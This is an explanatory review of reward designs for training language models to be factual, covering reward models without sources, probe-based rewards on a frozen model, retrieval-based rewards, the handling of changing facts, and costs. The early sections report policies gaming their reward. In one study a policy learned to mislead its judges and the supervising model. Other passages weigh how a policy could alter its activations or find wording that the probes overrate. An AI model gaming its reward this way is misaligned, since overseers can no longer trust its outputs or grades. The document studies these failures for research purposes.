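A judge's agreement with the large model on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how well it would work in training. Agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, for a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score, and 0.86 for a four-billion-parameter judge that had also learned from the large model's written reasoning. Yet the large model's grades kept rising for policies trained with the smaller judge and fell for those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

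Even that improvement was misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy that the large model graded highly, they found that the policy had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering the queries. A different judge also gave the policy high marks on a public benchmark. So a policy can exploit its reward model in ways that also mislead the supervisor that produced the labels.

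Goodfire's probes resemble the judges that failed, since they too learned only from verdicts. But during training, the share of caught errors that Gemini graded as resolved rose from 17% to 52%, which rules out the collapse that Liu and colleagues observed with score-only judges. The policy could still be misleading both the probes and Gemini. This is probably harder when the grader searches for evidence on a single claim than when it judges the overall quality of an answer, but the grading can still be lenient. In one randomly chosen example, the policy had described how the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* interferes with a lipid. Gemini accepted its repair as a correction, though the repair only denied this mechanism and gave a textbook account of what the lipid does, without saying what the bacterium does instead.

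Prasad and colleagues' main safeguard is to run the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma during training. Otherwise, the policy might change its own activations so that the probes scored the same false claim as true. With the frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, but the policy can still find wording that the probes overrate. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of training on signals from inside a model, treats changed activations and overrated wording as separate problems. It suggests that the second was avoidable here because the policy could easily find an honest strategy, which was to state what it knew and admit ignorance otherwise.

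After training, the probes selected equally good repairs from the frozen model's activations and the policy's own, which shows that training hadn't disrupted the activations they rely on. They may still separate good repairs from bad ones less well than before. Choosing the best of 32 repairs raised the share of resolved errors from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained one. The policy may already have learned most of what it could from the probes, or the probes may be unable to detect its remaining mistakes.

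Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probes, but accept that more training could change this. Goodfire's leaders are also cautious about the wider approach of using a model's internals to guide its training. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, they consider these techniques immature and think developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

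## Comparisons with rewards that keep their sources

Prasad and colleagues estimated the cost of a reward that searches the web but didn't train a policy with one, so their results don't show how much the policy lost because its reward had no sources. Other experiments compare rewards with and without sources, though several are about mathematics, where the source is an answer key.

### The missing test

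A reference-free control like the one Zhang, Chow and colleagues used would isolate the effect of sources. A second reward model would be trained on grades that the same supervisor gave without sources. Each reward model would then be used to train a policy, and a grader that had supplied neither set of labels would check the results. A non-exhaustive literature search found no published test of this kind.

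*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) comes closest. It compares two judges for the strategy game Freeciv, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same 3,592 pairs. One learns from labels based on game replays, and the other from the opinions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the replay labels on 68% of the pairs, but on only 49% of a subset called trap pairs. On pairs from new games, the judge trained on replays judged 61% of the trap pairs and 86% of the rest correctly, compared with 39% and 76% for the judge trained on opinions.

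So labels based on information that a judge never receives can improve its verdicts on new cases. This isn't quite the missing test, because the replays replaced GPT-5.6 Sol instead of giving it more information. Freeciv also has the same rules in every game, so a judge can apply what it learned from one game to another, which it couldn't do with founding years.

### Preferences from Wikipedia or from confidence

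An older paper, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), compared source-backed labels with source-free ones by training policies on them with DPO, so there was no separate reward model. Llama-1-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, and within each pair the preferred answer was the one whose claims had the higher average score. For the source-backed labels, FActScore checked the claims against Wikipedia. For the source-free labels, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group.

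The second score measures how consistently the model answers a question, but not whether the claim agrees with its usual answer. If Llama answered 1911 in 12 of 20 attempts, the claims "founded in 1911" and "founded in 1924" would both score 0.6. These preferences can teach a policy to write about subjects on which its answers are consistent, but not which year is right.

The table shows the share of facts that were correct in answers about new people and medical conditions. The first column of results is for models with supervised fine-tuning only.

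| Policy and task | Fine-tuning only | Preferences from confidence | Preferences from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 56.8% | 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 63.0% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 70.1% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 63.5% | 70.4% | 78.3% |

On biographies, preferences based on the model's confidence, without any source, achieved 75% to 88% of the gain from using sources, but on medical questions they achieved only 16% to 47%. The people in the biographies were well known, which probably helped. For Llama 2's biographies, both kinds of preference cut the number of wrong facts per answer from about 5 to 2, but the number of true facts rose from 12 to 17 with Wikipedia and fell to 11 with confidence.

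FActScore both labelled the Wikipedia preferences and graded the results, which favours the Wikipedia version. Human fact-checkers confirmed that this version improved Llama 1, but they didn't grade the confidence version. The comparison may also exaggerate what sources add, because the source-free labels relied on the factual knowledge in a seven-billion-parameter model. A large supervisor would contain much more, even without documents.

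### Mathematics without the answer key

In mathematics, a reward without sources can do as well as one that has the answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward from a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. This judge reads a problem and the policy's solution and returns a probability p that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor then calibrate it, meaning that they adjust p so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right:

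r = σ( a log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. The judge never received the reference answers to the training problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, after 100 training steps.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Judge without the answer key | 76.8% |
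| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge's reward raised accuracy by 4.65 points, while the random reward raised it by 0.65 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The random reward was a control, needed because Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained new policies on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1% without the key and 75.3% with it. With one run each, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the judge was clearly less reliable on these problems. On average, it gave the policy's answers a 28% probability of being right, when only 17% were. With partial credit for sound early steps added, right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the key gives 1 and 0.

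They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That would lower the inflated probabilities, but as long as a is positive, adjusting a and b can't change which of two answers the judge scores as more likely to be right.

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also found that the policy did as well without reference answers. Their 32-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on five mathematics competitions from 35.2% to 43.4% without references and to 43.2% with them. Yet before any training, references had made the judge's base model 16 points more accurate at judging. A much more accurate judge therefore doesn't always produce a better policy.

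These results probably don't extend to factual questions. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so a judge can work it out or look for a faulty step. Both judges are at least 15 times larger than the policy and can presumably solve many of the problems themselves, in which case the key adds little. But a judge can't work out the founding year of the Tarnbrook institute by reasoning, so a larger judge helps only if it has stored the year.

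Agnihotri and Kapoor found some evidence of this limit on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Before calibration, 87% of the mathematics answers that their judge scored above 0.9 were right, compared with 76% of the GPQA answers. They attribute the gap to the limited knowledge of a model this size, although only 49 GPQA answers scored above 0.9.

### Rewards that retrieve during training

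Checking a mathematics answer against a key takes almost no time. On the hard problems, a training step took about 4 minutes with the key and 13.5 minutes with the judge that replaced it. For factual answers, the reward that uses sources is usually the slow one, and several designs try to speed it up. In all of them, only the reward uses the sources, and the policy answers from memory both during and after training.

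A VeriScore reward extracts every claim from an answer, retrieves passages for each and returns the share of claims that the passages support. The binary reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* checks the whole answer at once for contradictions with eight retrieved passages, which makes it two to four times faster. In long answers by Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the binary reward, 51.7% with VeriScore and 66.9% with DPO. The paper also gives the starting rate as 61.9%, so its figure for the binary reward's relative reduction, 39%, is safer to rely on. VeriScore reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward.

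On short questions, the binary reward cut wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, mainly by teaching the policy to abstain when it couldn't answer correctly. When told to always give its best guess, the policy was about as accurate as before training. So even checking every answer against sources seems to have taught the policy few facts that it could use on new questions. The reward mostly taught it when to answer from memory, which a reward model without sources might also be able to teach.

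The binary reward penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail about an obscure subject such as the Tarnbrook institute goes unpenalised if none of the retrieved passages covers it. The researchers also discarded queries with fewer than three usable web pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects. The reward can also be too harsh on long answers, since one error lowers it as much as ten. An answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of contradicting a source, would earn the reward only 36% of the time.

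Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with both rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained four models with these rewards and compared the results with their own method. The scores combine the number of supported claims with their share of all claims, and are averaged over five tests of long answers.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' method |
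|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two smaller Qwen models barely changed with either reward. This doesn't directly contradict the original results, because a model that makes fewer errors but also states fewer facts may not score higher on this measure.

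The last column is more relevant to the reward pipeline. Luo and colleagues used web searches only to prepare the training data. VeriScore graded each step of a model's reasoning, and GPT-5 rewrote the final answers to rely on the steps that scored well. The model then learned to write its reasoning with a reliability label on each step, followed by the more careful answer. This method worked better than both rewards that used sources throughout training. Luo and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals, and GPT-5's rewriting may have contributed to the improvement. Still, the result suggests that labels collected in advance can be at least as useful as sources consulted during training.

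Counting words takes much less time than reading documents. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CorVer, which uses a small model to pick out the subject and object of each sentence, then uses an index to count how often their words occur close together in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward is −0.2 for a count of zero, −0.1 for 1 to 4, 0 for 5 to 19, and 0.1 for 20 or more. The index software, Infini-gram, takes about 20 milliseconds per count on a different, very large corpus. Training two Qwen models with CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, compared with 10 to 19 hours for four other factuality rewards.

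The counts are a crude signal. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with counts of at least 20 were correct, but so were 24% of those with a count of zero. CorVer also ignores the relation between subject and object, so it can't distinguish "founded in 1911" from "closed in 1911". If Wikipedia mentioned the Tarnbrook institute only three times, even a sentence giving its true founding year would receive a reward of −0.1.

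CorVer therefore also rewards final answers that match a reference. Training with both signals raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on five sets of factual questions from 30.3% to 37.7%, while either signal alone raised it to only about 32.5%. Across six models, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points on questions about the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 points on the least popular quarter. Models are more likely to know facts about popular subjects already, so much of this improvement could come from drawing out knowledge they already had.

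Fan and colleagues argue that even a noisy count provides outside evidence about facts that neither the policy nor a judge without retrieval has learned. A retrieval-free reward model has no such evidence when it scores a claim about a new fact.

### When the facts change

Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro on 1 January 2023. Suppose a supervisor had searched the web in 2022 to grade answers about Croatia's currency. A reward model trained on those grades would still score "kuna" high and "euro" low after the change. If a newer policy had learned about the euro in pretraining, this reward would train it to give the outdated answer.

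A reward with sources avoids this problem only if the sources are current. A live search would find the change, but the cached pages in *Train for Truth* and CorVer's copy of Wikipedia would both need replacing. CorVer could still be wrong with a new copy, because articles about Croatia's history still mention the kuna.

Developers can correct the reward model by having the supervisor search again and regrade the answers, then retraining on the new grades. But they first have to find out which facts have changed, and correcting one fact may not correct others that depend on it. When Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro, for example, the number of countries using the euro also rose from 19 to 20. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that learning many new facts this way would be slow and would damage some existing knowledge. New labels may help even less if the reward model is a probe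 on a frozen model that has only learned about the kuna. Switching to a newer underlying model would be more likely to fix that. Correcting the reward model also doesn't correct a policy that has already trained on its scores.

Developers could also include the date of the supervisor's search in the reward model's input. Grades from 2022 and 2023 would then no longer conflict, because their inputs would have different dates. This would keep the old facts, separate from the new ones, but the reward model would still have no information about changes after its last labels.

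### Mixed designs

Developers can combine both kinds of reward by using the reward model for most answers and retrieving sources only when its confidence seems low. Suppose 20% of answers depend on facts that the reward model hasn't learned, so it judges them correctly only half the time, and it is right about 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 86%. Sending a random tenth of the answers to a supervisor that uses sources and is right 95% of the time would raise this to only 87%. If 70% of the answers sent depended on facts the reward model hasn't learned, accuracy would rise to 89%.

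The reward model's own score may be a poor guide to which answers to send to the supervisor. According to Kang and colleagues, the model gives unfamiliar claims a default score that depends on its training labels. A conservative reward model might score all of these claims near 0.1, which looks like a confident rejection. A rule that sends only answers with scores near 0.5 would miss them.

A better rule might test whether the query is familiar, for example by sampling several answers from the reward model's base model and checking whether they agree, as Tian and colleagues did. This check is needed only once per query. It would miss widespread misconceptions, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

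It also makes sense to send all the answers to a query to the same grader. If the supervisor graded some and the reward model graded the rest, an answer could win because its grader was more lenient. One search can also serve the whole group.

In another mixed design, the supervisor regularly uses sources to grade a sample of the policy's latest answers, and the reward model is retrained on the graded answers. Comparing the supervisor's grades with the reward model's scores before retraining would also show whether the policy had begun to exploit the reward model, as happened with the small judges tested by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

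There is some evidence that a judge benefits from training on the policy's own answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained their judge on answers from different models. The policy averaged 43.4% on the competitions when those answers came from its own starting model, 41.1% and 40.4% when they came from two other models, and 41.9% with an untrained judge. Much of the lead over the untrained judge comes from a single competition. On the other four, the policy averaged 45.9% with the judge trained on its starting model's answers and 45.7% with the untrained one. Aggarwal and colleagues collected the policy's answers only once, so they didn't test repeated relabelling.

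This estimate of the cost of combining both designs uses the typical run in *Train for Truth*, which has 32,000 queries and eight answers to each. It assumes that each answer contains one claim to check, that a search costs 3.5 cents (the price Prasad and colleagues used), and that the supervisor's reading and grading cost another 1.5 cents per answer. The mixed scheme sends a tenth of the queries to the supervisor and relabels answers to 250 queries on eight occasions.

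| Work for the supervisor | Queries | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the entire run | 32,000 | 256,000 | $4,960 |
| Initial labels for the reward model | 20,000 | 80,000 | $1,900 |
| Grading a tenth of the queries | 3,200 | 25,600 | $496 |
| Relabelling | 2,000 | 16,000 | $310 |

The mixed scheme costs $2,706 for the first policy, excluding the cost of training and running the reward model. That is 55% of the cost of using the supervisor throughout. If the developers can reuse the reward model, each further policy costs $806, or 16% of the cost of using the supervisor throughout. At these prices, a developer training a single policy on short answers might reasonably pay for the supervisor throughout, unless waiting for its grades would slow training too much.
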